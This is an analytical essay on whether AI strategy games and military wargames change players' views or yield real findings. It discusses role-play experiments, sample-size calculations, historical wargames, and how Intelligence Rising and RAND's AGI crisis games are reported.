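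Janis and Leon Mann (1965) ran a more emotional experiment with 26 young women who smoked. Fourteen of them played a patient with lung cancer who waited for her diagnosis, heard it from an experimenter playing the doctor, and talked about the operation she would need. The other 12 listened to a recording of one of these sessions. Two weeks later, the role-players said they were smoking an average of 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day, and the listeners 4.8 fewer. Mann and Janis followed the women up after 18 months and reported that the role-players had still cut down more.

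The study suggests that a single session can change a habit for 18 months, which would give AI game organisers good reason to hope for lasting effects. But it was tiny, and the women reported their own smoking to researchers who had just put them through a frightening scene about it, so a demand effect is likely. Later attempts had mixed results, and a replication by Lichtenstein, Keutzer and Himes (1969) did not find the same effect on smoking.

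Whether role-play makes people's beliefs more accurate is also a separate question from how much it changes them. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so the women who became more afraid of it moved towards the truth, but the students who argued that most cinemas would soon close might have been moving away from it. Role-play can apparently move people towards whatever position the organiser assigns, so it is a method of persuasion that can also be used for teaching when the organiser is right.

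An organiser can easily check whether playing a role changes players' views by assigning roles at random. If players assigned to represent Washington leave more favourable to export controls than players assigned to represent Beijing in the same game, the difference must come from the role, since everyone saw the same events. This comparison doesn't work if people choose their own roles, because players who are already hawkish may choose hawkish roles.

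### Imagining an outcome

Other experiments have found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll (1978) found a similar effect with a university football team's coming season. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

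Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same pattern for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested for a crime. They also tested behaviour by describing the benefits of cable television, then a new product, to some residents of an Arizona city and asking others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second signed up. Imagining a purchase can be a reason to make it, so this result is about persuasion as much as belief, but it shows that the effect can outlast the interview and influence a real decision.

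Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and tiredness, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made it seem less likely. An AI game in which players can't work out how the AI would take over might therefore leave them less worried about the danger than a lecture would.

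In a 1991 review of this research, Derek Koehler proposed a broader explanation than availability. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to treat it temporarily as true. This changes how they see the problem, interpret evidence and search for more, and some of the change persists after the task. The most reliable way to reduce the effect, among those Koehler reviewed, was to make people consider how things could turn out differently.

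Working through scenarios can distort experts' judgment too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they judged so many scenarios likely that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The specialists most open to new ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

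AI strategy games create nearly ideal conditions for the effect. To play, participants have to accept the premise, for instance that AI will automate AI research by 2027, and they then spend hours explaining how one event led to the next. They may leave more confident in that future without getting any evidence for it, because everything that happened after the briefing came from the designers, the facilitator, the dice and the other players.

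### Better calibrated, or just more convinced

Organisers can reasonably reply that a player who has never thought about an AI copying itself to other computers has overlooked that risk, not judged it to be low. If the game makes them raise their estimate from almost nothing to 5 percent, they may well be closer to the truth, even though they have seen no new evidence.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) provide strong support for this reply. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers left major causes out of the diagram, people hardly raised their estimate for "all other problems". Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A good game can show players possibilities they have overlooked, which would be valuable for officials who plan for emergencies.

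Both accounts predict that a player's estimate will rise, so a rise can't distinguish between them. Forecasts that can be checked later would be a better test. The organiser would ask players and a control group how likely various events are to happen within a year, including some related to the game's story and some unrelated to it. The Brier score for each event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score means a more accurate forecast.

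If players raise their forecasts for ten such events from 5 to 30 percent each, the average scores depend on how many of the events happen:

| Events that happen | Score at 5 percent | Score at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Three of ten | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| One of ten | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The same change of mind is an improvement in the first row and a mistake in the second. Near-term forecasts are an imperfect guide to views about human extinction, and ten events are too few for a firm conclusion. But if a game makes players worse at forecasting the next year of AI policy, an organiser has little reason to think it improves their forecasts of the next twenty years.

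Another test could use the AI Futures Project's exercise, in which dice set the AI's values. The roll is random, so it gives players no evidence about how likely real AI systems are to have hostile values. After each session, the organiser could ask everyone how likely it is that the first superhuman AI will put its own survival ahead of human welfare, then compare sessions with different rolls. A consistent difference would show the imagination effect in an AI game. The test needs dozens of sessions because everyone in a session shares one roll, but it adds only one question to each.

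Organisers can also use Tetlock's check within a single survey. They list mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility and ask for the probability of each separately. If the total is about 100% before the game and 140% afterwards, players have raised some probabilities without lowering the others to match. To reduce this problem, the facilitator can follow Koehler's advice and spend part of the debrief asking how the same opening could have led to a different ending.

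### Players who chase points

The effects of role-play and imagination depend on players taking the story seriously, and some do not. In research on military classrooms, "gamer mode" means that players concentrate on beating the game and stop treating it as a representation of anything real. Frank (2011), in *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, studied cadets at the Swedish National Defence College who played a commercial strategy game in a war science course. When the computer produced a battle result they found implausible, the cadets could enter gamer mode and reject the idea that the game portrayed warfare accurately.

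AI strategy games give players many chances to slip into gamer mode. In the online session of Intelligence Rising, the American player was at least partly in this mode when he kept playing to win, although a rival's victory would have been safer. His remorse afterwards suggests that he still learned something from the session. A facilitator's improvised ruling can have the same effect as the computer's strange battle result, especially on experts who know why the ruling is wrong.

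Designers of military games still often want competition. Combe (2021), in *Educational Wargaming*, describes *Able Archer 83*, a card game about the 1983 nuclear scare designed by students at the US Marine Corps' staff college. Each player has defined conditions for winning, and anyone who drives the alert level to its maximum loses. Combe argues that officers concentrate harder when they compete, and that strong feelings help them remember. The evidence for the game itself is preliminary, and Combe acknowledges a gap in research on using wargames to teach adults.

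Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, go further and argue that the things teachers regard as problems during a wargame are harmless or even desirable. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they say that to learn from a game, players need to be fully absorbed in it and then step back to reflect on it in the debrief. A player who stops in the middle of a crisis to ask what the lesson is will have a poorer experience to reflect on. The danger is that players stay absorbed in the game after it ends and spend the debrief arguing about who should have won.

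This is a convincing account of the American player, who reflected only after the game was over. But it rests on earlier research, interviews and experience of running wargames, and no experiment has yet shown that absorbed players learn more once they have reflected. It also applies only to teaching. In an analysis game, the moves are the data, and if a player made a move to score points, reflecting on it afterwards doesn't make it evidence of what a government would do.

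### A trial of an AI strategy game

An organiser could settle much of this with a randomised trial. The organiser would randomly assign people who sign up to either the game or a seminar of the same length, in which the same facilitator presents the same facts about AI and leads a discussion. Both groups would answer the same survey at the end and again three months later. The main practical question is how many participants the trial would need.

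The answer depends on assumptions, and nobody has measured the most important ones for an AI game:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the game | 0.3 | The average effect on attitudes of one session in the health trials |
| Risk of a false alarm | 5 percent | Convention |
| Chance of detecting a real effect (power) | 80 percent | Convention |
| Players in a game | 12 | The upper end of a typical session |
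| Correlation between players in the same game | 0.1 | A guess, to be replaced after a pilot |

The first step treats every participant as independent. The number needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups in the trial, is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The formula multiplies by 2 because chance affects the averages of both arms. Squaring the sum of the unrounded values gives about 7.85, so with *d* = 0.3 the formula gives 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per arm.

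Players in the same game are not independent, however. They share a facilitator, a story and an ending, and if one session happens to be terrifying, all twelve players may leave more worried. A correlation of 0.1 means that a tenth of the total variation in answers is between sessions, and the rest is between people in the same session. The number of people must then grow by a factor called the design effect:

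1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of players in a game and *ρ* is the correlation. With 12 players and a correlation of 0.1 this is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Multiplying 175 by 2.1 gives 367.5, or 368 people per arm. Dividing by 12 and rounding up gives 31 games. If the seminars also have 12 people and the same correlation, the trial needs 31 of those too.

The assumptions matter a great deal, as the number of games needed in each arm shows:

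| Effect | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 69 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 23 | 31 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 17 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the formula is less accurate with few sessions. A game would need to beat a seminar by 0.3, a harder test than many of the health games faced. An organiser who expects only a small advantage over a good seminar should use the top row for planning.

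The trial costs less if the control group waits and plays after the final survey. Its members then don't influence one another, so the trial needs about 271 people per arm, or 23 games before that survey. People are also more likely to accept this design, since everyone who signs up eventually gets to play. But it can show only that the game changes views compared with doing nothing, and a seminar might change them just as much.

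Surveying participants before the game also reduces the number of sessions needed, because first answers predict much of the variation in later ones. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.68, as in *World Climate*, the version with seminars would need about 24 sessions per arm instead of 31. The reduction is modest because first answers don't predict which sessions will turn out to be terrifying. Without a first survey, the trial would need about 34 sessions per arm if a fifth of the participants didn't answer the final one.

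The organiser should choose one main question before the first session and publish that choice. With six separate questions, each tested at the 5 percent level, a game that has no effect would still appear to have at least one about a quarter of the time. A knowledge test, a set of scorable forecasts and a question about a specific policy would all be worth including, but only one of them can be the main result.

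Running thirty-one games is feasible for this field, since Intelligence Rising and RAND's crisis games have each had more sessions than that. Several organisers could share a trial if they agreed on one script and one survey. Recruitment is the difficulty, because the full design needs more than 700 people. That is feasible with students and junior policy staff, but no country has that many senior officials who are free for an afternoon and willing to be assigned at random.

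## Military experience of mixing training and analysis

Armed forces have used games for both training and analysis for more than a century. Some of these games were followed by a war, so their findings can be compared with what happened. Experiments on players can show whether a game changes minds, but not whether its findings about the world are right. In the best-known military success, training and analysis helped each other, while in other cases a useful exercise gave a misleading picture of war.

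### Western Approaches

By January 1942 German submarines were threatening the convoys that supplied Britain across the Atlantic. The Royal Navy created the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool under Captain Gilbert Roberts, with a staff made up mostly of young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, says the unit ran three kinds of game. It replayed recent attacks on convoys to find better tactics, taught those tactics to escort commanders, and tested a strategic plan for groups of warships to rush to convoys under attack.

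*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) includes a detailed history of the unit by Paul Strong. In its games, a floor marked in squares served as the ocean, and each turn represented two minutes. Players commanding escorts looked through slits in a canvas screen, which limited their view as darkness and distance would in a real battle. The staff drew the U-boat's track in brown chalk, which the players behind the screen could not see.

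Roberts started with a convoy of 32 merchant ships that had sailed in December 1941 with 17 escorts. Escorts usually responded to an attack by rushing to where the U-boat seemed to be. After replaying the battle from the enemy's side, Roberts's team concluded that the U-boat had slipped between the columns of merchant ships, fired, dived and let the convoy pass overhead. They devised a tactic called Raspberry, in which most of the escorts dropped back at a one-word signal and swept towards the convoy from behind with sonar. About 5,000 officers took the unit's week-long course during the war.

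Training and analysis helped each other here. The players were the escort commanders whose decisions the unit wanted to improve, so nobody had to guess whether they resembled the real decision-makers. Veterans brought recent experience to the courses. Teaching a tactic also tested it, since officers who could not carry out a manoeuvre on the floor were unlikely to manage it at sea in the dark. Graduates went back to the convoys, and some returned to tell Roberts what had happened. He could also check his picture of the enemy against intelligence reports and interrogations of captured U-boat crews.

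However, this well-known history is less certain than it seems. Strong relies heavily on a biography based on Roberts's own recollections. In *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, a talk that draws on Admiralty files, Carlson (2025) points out that Roberts wrote most of his memoirs more than twenty years after the war. Carlson argues that Raspberry was modified from a manoeuvre by another officer, Frederic Walker, and that the unit mostly refined other people's tactics. He also accuses Roberts of cheating as adjudicator in the unit's most famous game. In that game, Admiral Sir Max Horton played a U-boat captain and lost five times in a row to Janet Okell, an eighteen-year-old member of staff.

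Carlson also says German documents contradict Roberts's belief that U-boats fired from inside the convoy. But Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, describe the most successful German captains doing this, so Roberts may have been right only about the best captains. Lloyd and colleagues credit the unit with creating tactics as well as teaching them, but on this point they cite Strong and the books Carlson criticises, so they don't settle the dispute.

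If Carlson is right, the unit was above all an excellent school, which makes it weaker evidence that one organisation can use games equally well for training and analysis. Its tactics still had to work at sea, whoever invented them, but it was easier to identify bad tactics there than to measure how good the others were. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May 1943, but Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to a long build-up of escorts, weapons, sensors, training, tactics and air cover. According to Carlson, the navy cancelled Raspberry that month and replaced it with another manoeuvre.

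British analysts outside the unit also worked out how the Germans could have done better. Two naval studies considered U-boats firing salvos from long range into the mass of ships in a convoy. Lloyd and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation based on two real convoys and found that it would have sunk many more ships. The Germans never adopted it, partly because they lacked comparable research and celebrated individual captains. Someone playing an enemy can therefore find a move that the real enemy never makes, which helps in preparing for the worst but does not predict what the enemy will do.

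### The Naval War College and the Pacific war

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan. In 1950 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that so many people had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks. Advocates of wargaming often quote this speech as evidence that the games predicted the war.

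Curry tested the claim by playing many of the period's professional naval wargames himself and comparing the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with what happened:

| The 1936 rules and scenarios | The war of 1941–45 |
|---|---|
| One decisive battle between the largest warships | Many smaller actions, with air power dominant |
| Most gunfire by day | Most gunfire by night, when the Japanese fought well |
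| Central control of the fleet | Local decisions after sudden torpedo hits |
| A minor role for aircraft | A major role for aircraft |
| No convoys | Important convoys |
| No understanding of Japan's Long Lance torpedo | Heavy damage from it in surface battles |

Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone. Designers had to cover battles they thought unlikely, and they could not include weapons that American intelligence had missed. Students could also learn things from play that the rules did not emphasise. The historian John Lillard, whose concluding chapter Downes-Martin and colleagues reprint, finds growing awareness of air power in the college's records from as early as 1923. He argues that years of games and exercises at sea had exposed the weaknesses of a fleet built around battleships, which helps explain why Nimitz left seven battleships out of the Battle of Midway.

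Lillard also credits the games with helping to shift American strategy from a rapid thrust across the Pacific to a slower advance from base to base. But he rejects a literal reading of Nimitz's claim, because the navy met many unpleasant surprises besides the kamikazes. The games were particularly poor at developing submarine tactics. The navy had barely tested its torpedoes but believed that they worked, and wrote the games' rules accordingly. The torpedoes had crippling faults, which took years of war to diagnose and correct.

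The college played four to six two-sided games a year for 22 years, or roughly 90 to 130 in all. None of them could reveal the faulty torpedoes, because every game assumed that they worked. The variety that Nimitz praised also makes his claim weaker evidence that the games forecast the war. If players try a war in enough different ways, most real events will resemble something in one of the games. A prediction would have required the games to show beforehand which version was most likely.

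The games are easier to defend as teaching. Lillard says the college taught officers how to make decisions without telling them which decisions to make. Students played both sides and tried to win, and he finds no evidence that anyone altered the results to favour the American side. Most of the navy's senior leaders had been through the games, which gave them shared habits and a common language. Nobody knows how the same officers would have fought without the games, but Lillard's argument doesn't depend on the games having predicted the war.

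### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 was both a test of new concepts and a very large exercise for the forces involved. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, Congress had ordered the experiment, which combined live and computer-simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. The command wanted to assess whether a joint task force could carry out Rapid Decisive Operations, a new approach to war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports that the exercise lasted three weeks and cost $250 million.

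The American force was Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Red attacked first and sank much of Blue's fleet in the simulation. The encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* puts the loss at sixteen warships, while *Gaming the Wargames* (2021), from the military training publisher Halldale, puts it at nineteen. The organisers suspended play, restored the fleet and started again.

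They also restricted Red. Halldale reports that Red could no longer fire on the invading aircraft and paratroopers or use chemical weapons, and had to move its air defences into the open. Van Riper quit within a week. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until the government released part of it in 2024. It deals with limits on Red's free play that could affect the evaluation of the concepts. Van Riper had searched the planning documents for the criteria for judging the concepts, and he added his own assessments, which he called subjective. He therefore objected to the evaluation as well as to having to fight again, because Blue's success could not show that the new concepts worked if Red could not use its best moves.

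The organisers had a practical reason to restart the exercise. According to Halldale, Congress had required a live component in which troops forced their way into enemy territory. If the exercise had ended after Red's first strike, thousands of people would have lost the practice they had come for. Restricting Red's air defences also makes sense in training, because paratroopers can't rehearse a landing if the simulation has already shot down their aircraft.

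These reasons justify the second run as practice. But in its final report the command also called the experiment "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The encyclopedia article quotes the command's admission that it eventually constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* also reports that the command's review acknowledged constraints that ensured Blue's victory.

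Despite the scripting, people reported success. SIGNAL, a trade magazine, wrote that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts. The commander of Blue's air forces told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had broken through the enemy's air defences and opened the way for other forces. Stealth may have made this possible, but readers cannot conclude that without knowing what orders Red's air defences were under.

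Red's opening success did not prove a serious weakness either, because it came from a single run and could have depended on luck, on Van Riper's skill or on how the computers modelled ships and missiles. The organisers could have treated the weakness as a hypothesis, reset the live exercise openly for training, and rerun the opening in simulation with both sides free to act.

### Training simulations that commanders want to reuse

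Many commanders finish a training exercise by asking whether their plan is valid, according to *Closing the Gap Between Simulations for Training and Wargaming* (Erickson and Heath, 2019), a Winter Simulation Conference paper by two US Army officers. The question is reasonable, since staffs spend far more time with training simulations than with any analytical tool. They are also reluctant to send their questions to a distant analysis centre and wait months for a report.

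Time is one obstacle. Most training simulations run at the speed of real events so that staff can practise with the command systems they would use in war. An exercise usually takes about a year to prepare and lasts five to ten days, so it covers only a few days of war and is very hard to repeat. A commander whose plan succeeds once can't tell whether the plan was good or just lucky, because even a plan that would fail three times in ten will probably succeed in a single run.

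The data are another problem. Erickson and Heath say that exercises typically record little beyond how much equipment each side destroyed, which may have little to do with whether the mission succeeded. Organisers also feed in prepared events to give the staff something to practise on. If a staff faces five cyberattacks in a week, the number may reflect the training objectives rather than how often a real enemy would attack.

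A game's model may be good enough for practice but wrong in ways that matter to a plan. Curry compared declassified tactical games from the Cold War. The chance that a Soviet T-62 tank would hit and kill a stationary British Chieftain 750 metres away ranged from 6 percent over 30 seconds of combat in one set of rules to 96 percent for a single shot in another. Officers can practise sending reports and giving orders with either number, but they can't use both to decide whether a defensive line would hold.

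Curry also found timing errors in modern computer training simulations. In one, soldiers sit close together in a classroom, so they pass on orders and regroup after storming a building much faster than soldiers in a real attack, who are scattered and shaken. In another, a brigade of 3,000 people responds as quickly as a platoon of 30. An analyst who used either program to estimate how long an attack takes would get too low a figure.

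Analysts usually leave people out of simulations so that they can repeat them. Erickson and Heath say that these simulations are often run hundreds or thousands of times, but without human players who can adapt. Their example of what can go wrong is an American helicopter strike in Iraq in March 2003, a type of operation that Army staffs had rehearsed in simulated exercises for a decade. The enemy brought down two helicopters, and all the others returned with damage from small-arms fire. Erickson and Heath blame the simulations for not representing an unpredictable, adaptable enemy.

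They propose that the staff plan for a day, let the computer run through a month of war, study the results and plan again. They also want simulations to run faster, need fewer operators and collect better data. These changes would show staffs more of the long-term consequences of their decisions and make repetition easier. But in the helicopter case, repetition would have helped only if someone had thought to include local people with rifles, which is much easier to think of afterward.

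The benefits of the training are also largely unproven, as with classroom wargames. Halldale quotes Heath and another defence analyst, Yuna Huh Wong, as saying that little or no empirical research shows that wargaming promotes learning, creative thinking or problem solving.

### What a game about AGI can match

Three conditions help explain the difference between these cases: an outside check on results, repeated games, and the freedom to reach unwelcome results. Western Approaches had all three, including the freedom to find that a favoured tactic failed. The Naval War College repeated its games and played them honestly, but the fullest check on its assumptions came only with the war. After Millennium Challenge produced an unwelcome result, its organisers removed Red's freedom to produce another. The training exercises that Erickson and Heath describe are so hard to repeat that a commander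 cannot trust a single result.

Roberts at Western Approaches could hear how a tactic had worked in the latest convoy battle, but a game about AGI has no such outside check because no government has yet managed the arrival of AGI. Organisers can still check parts of a game. They can time how long a real committee takes to meet, ask lawyers whether a minister could delay a model's release, or reconstruct real AI incidents and see whether the game's rules would have allowed them. These checks couldn't confirm an ending in which a superintelligence takes over, but they could show that an ending depends on a mistake about how governments or laboratories work now.

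AI strategy games can be run repeatedly, as Intelligence Rising and RAND's crisis games have shown. But if every session assumes fast AI progress, that assumption is like the Americans' belief that their faulty torpedoes worked, and no number of sessions will test it.

Whether a game can produce an unwelcome answer depends mostly on the organiser. The working group of experienced wargamers led by Downes-Martin recommends that the sponsor's side be able to lose and that sponsors neither play that side nor adjudicate. It also wants an independent board to review the whole game, from its assumptions to its analysis. The group borrows three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, face career pressure, and work in a field where nobody expects results to repeat exactly. It adds that these signs call for precautions but do not prove wrongdoing.

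These precautions matter most where designers run the sessions and judge the moves themselves, as in Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures exercise has an at least partly open ending, since both humans and AIs have won it, but its premise rules out slow AI progress. Before a session, an organiser could write down a result that would count against their own view and ask an outsider whether the rules allow it. If the organiser later restarts the game or forbids a successful move, they should report that along with the original result.

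## When teaching games about AI are cited as findings

Most people who hear about an AI strategy game know it only from a summary or news story, which usually leaves out the conditions under which the players acted. Intelligence Rising, RAND's crisis games and the AI Futures Project's exercise all teach their players something, but people also cite them in claims about the future of AI. Their organisers have published enough for readers to see where some of those claims came from.

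### How Intelligence Rising came to "validate" alarm

In March 2025, Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI* that a project simulating AI's future "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The project was Intelligence Rising, and the evidence came from the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Before the news story, the facilitators had recalled what happened in the games, grouped their recollections into patterns and drawn advice from them, and some caveats disappeared at each step.

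During a session, the facilitator knows whether a war began with a player's own idea, a die roll or a hint from the facilitator. Facilitators could record this on the documentation form, but they completed it for only 17 of the 43 games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew twelve recurring patterns from the facilitators' recollections and described their frequency in words, not numbers. For example, a race between technology firms "generally" emerges, and firms "often" neglect safety internally while promising it to governments. "Generally" could mean 25 of the 43 games or 42 of them. However, they link each pattern to a game mechanic, so a careful reader can see where the rules may have contributed. They also limit the main conclusions in their abstract to "this simulated environment".

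The study then offers advice to decision-makers, which is its largest step because the advice applies to the real world. One insight from play, according to the abstract, is that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Cooperation is bound to be crucial in a game where one team's unsafe system can ruin everyone. It may be just as crucial in reality, but showing that requires facts about real states and companies, which the game can't provide.

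Axios kept some useful context. Its readers learn that people play the game around a table with cards and dice, that a session takes four to five hours, and that its creators are academics. They do not learn how many games there were, that the designers built the game mainly for teaching, or that the conclusions rely on facilitators' memories. The conclusions Axios lists also depend on the rules to very different degrees:

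| Conclusion in Axios | What the rules and facilitators contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Firms race, and neglect the safety they promise governments | Companies start in a position to race ahead, and the rules reward a lead | The gap between what they promised and what they did |
| Governments that fall behind sometimes attack the leader | Everyone can see which step leads to AGI | The decision to attack, at least once after a hint from the facilitator |
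| Misinformation and bias cause trouble well before very powerful AI | The designers attached these harms to early steps on the technology tree | How much attention to give them |
| AI can take wildly diverging paths | Dice, and freedom to propose almost any policy | The policies themselves |

The third conclusion comes almost entirely from the designers, since players could hardly avoid harms that the technology tree introduces early. The broken safety promises are more interesting because, although the rules give companies a reason to hurry, players chose to reassure governments while doing so. An investigator could also compare real companies' promises with their spending.

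A game can validate alarm only if its outcome could also have been reassuring. Intelligence Rising met this condition in principle, because its players were free to cooperate. But its designers already expected a dangerous race and set up the game to teach people about one, so frequent races add little support for that expectation. SIGNAL also reported that Millennium Challenge had "validated" new military concepts, although the organisers had restricted what the enemy team could do.

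Gruetzemacher told Axios that a change of power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the race, and added that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". He may be right, but the remark moves from the game to current politics, and readers will probably assume that the game supports both claims. To test the effect of a change of power with a game, an organiser would have to assign different kinds of American administration to sessions at random and compare the results.

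He also said that in-person games are more engaging, because online players lose interest or start answering emails. Axios gives this as the reason the board game's results are more instructive. Engagement helps teaching, and distracted players produce poor data, but absorbed players can still behave unrealistically, for example by chasing points.

Gruetzemacher hoped to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to help them see the need for coordination on AI development. This is a legitimate aim for a teaching game, but it becomes a problem if the game is also used as the evidence for the view it teaches. An official who has read that the game validated the alarm will arrive knowing what conclusion the organisers expect, which makes a demand effect more likely.

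### The claim that no team waited

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed the release of radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, though teams in some games did pause before reaching AGI. The first result is the most quotable, and someone could easily shorten it to the false claim that players never slow down for safety.

Even the accurate version needs a number next to it. Suppose that every game is an independent trial and that each has the same probability *p* of producing a team that waits. The probability that nobody waits in *n* games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

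*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 43 games the bound is about 7 percent. In other words, if groups really waited more than 7 percent of the time, a run of 43 games without a single delay would be quite unlikely. If a reader counts only the 17 games with completed forms, the bound rises to about 16 percent. Other reasonable ways of counting give still higher figures:

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Trials with a delay | Upper bound |
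|---|---|---|---|
| Every game | 43 | 0 | 7% |
| Every game, with one forgotten exception | 43 | 1 | 11% |
| Every game with a completed form | 17 | 0 | 16% |
| Every game with a form, with one exception | 17 | 1 | 25% |
| Each facilitator | 3 | 0 | 63% |

For the rows with an exception, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing at most one delay is 5 percent. These rows allow for an exception because, in the early online session, China reportedly spent years on safety validation before it fully deployed its system. The last row covers the extreme case in which the way each facilitator presented the choice determined the answer, so that all of one facilitator's games count as a single trial.

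The true number of trials is uncertain for other reasons too. Facilitators offered the option of waiting in "almost all" games, so some teams never had it. Games that paused before AGI may never have reached the decision. If only 30 games reached it, the bound would be 9.5 percent. In some games, more than one team could deploy a system, which adds decisions, but these are not independent because the teams were reacting to each other.

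All these bounds describe what would happen if similar people played under the same rules with the same facilitators. They are not direct evidence of what a real company would do. A company may have months to decide, employees who object, and legal liability if something goes wrong. It also has investors and revenue at stake, which could make it less willing to wait than the players were. No calculation based on the games can show which of these pressures would have more effect.

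An accurate one-sentence version would be: "In almost all of 43 games, played mostly by people already interested in AI risk, three facilitators offered teams the option of waiting, and they recall no team that chose it for safety reasons." This is still short enough to quote, and it includes who remembered the result and how many games it came from.

### How players' views become RAND's recommendations

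RAND's crisis games are better documented. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 games run between April 2025 and May 2026. Each lasted two hours and usually had 10 to 16 players. The players came from three continents and included former officials, business leaders, people from civil society, AI policy specialists and think tank staff. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven two-hour games in which former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's senior security advisers. Another RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios.

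According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the simulations both prepare policymakers and others for disruption and help to test strategies and inform policy. Smith and colleagues' 2025 report on the robot insurgency games gives the fullest account of how RAND draws conclusions from play. The researchers wanted to know which issues participants struggled to understand, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (plans prepared in advance for a certain kind of crisis) they thought the government needed.

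In the robot insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. A notetaker records what players ask for and any needs their discussion implies. RAND analysts review the notes and list the issues, capabilities and playbooks. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, moving from players' key issues to capabilities such as biological surveillance and early warning, and then to playbooks that would use them.

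This method is good at producing a broad list of needs, but it doesn't rank them. Players give up nothing when they ask for a new capability, so every session tends to add to the list. The organisers could give players a fixed number of points to divide among their requests, which would show what they wanted most. They could also mark which needs players stated and which the notetaker inferred.

Some of the needs the report lists come partly from the scenario. In the first turn, the government is considering whether to shut down digital systems. Players in all four games then wanted to shut down infected machines, and the report lists a targeted shutdown capability as a need. But players added important details, pointing out that companies would have to cooperate, that many of the robots might come from abroad, and that a compromised machine might ignore anything except a physical switch.

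The scenario also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so all four groups predictably wanted better ways to trace an attack. Their reasons were more informative. Players wanted a forceful response to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. A government could hardly do both, so misidentifying the attacker might ruin the response.

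Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group had only current or former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts. Both groups wanted faster attribution, so that finding doesn't depend on the analysts alone. But RAND had invited some policymakers because they had shown an interest in AI, so the players may have been readier than most officials to spend money on AI threats.

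The Societal Warfare report shows how a premise can turn into a recommendation. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI and jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. According to RAND, players "found" that hostile narratives succeed because their targets already distrust government and AI companies. From this, RAND concludes that trust in AI is a national security variable, and it recommends treating public trust as a national security priority through measures such as retraining workers and teaching people about AI.

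The players were explaining a fictional campaign whose design already included public grievances, and they could not observe what makes a real population believe propaganda. Their explanation is plausible, and a researcher could test it by showing the same messages to people with different levels of trust. Until someone does, "players suggested" would be more accurate than "players found".

It is also unclear whose recommendations these are. The summary first describes them as things players felt would be needed, then says that "the authors recommend" them. The difference matters because authors can draw on research the players never saw, while players' recommendations show what one group wanted after playing through a crisis for two hours.

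For the 26 economic and societal games, an internal RAND AI tool synthesised the notes, and RAND then reviewed the findings for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of pages of discussion, but reviewers can spot a false statement in a summary more easily than an omission, especially if only one player made the omitted point. The separate human analysis in the Naval War College's Global 21 was a stronger check.

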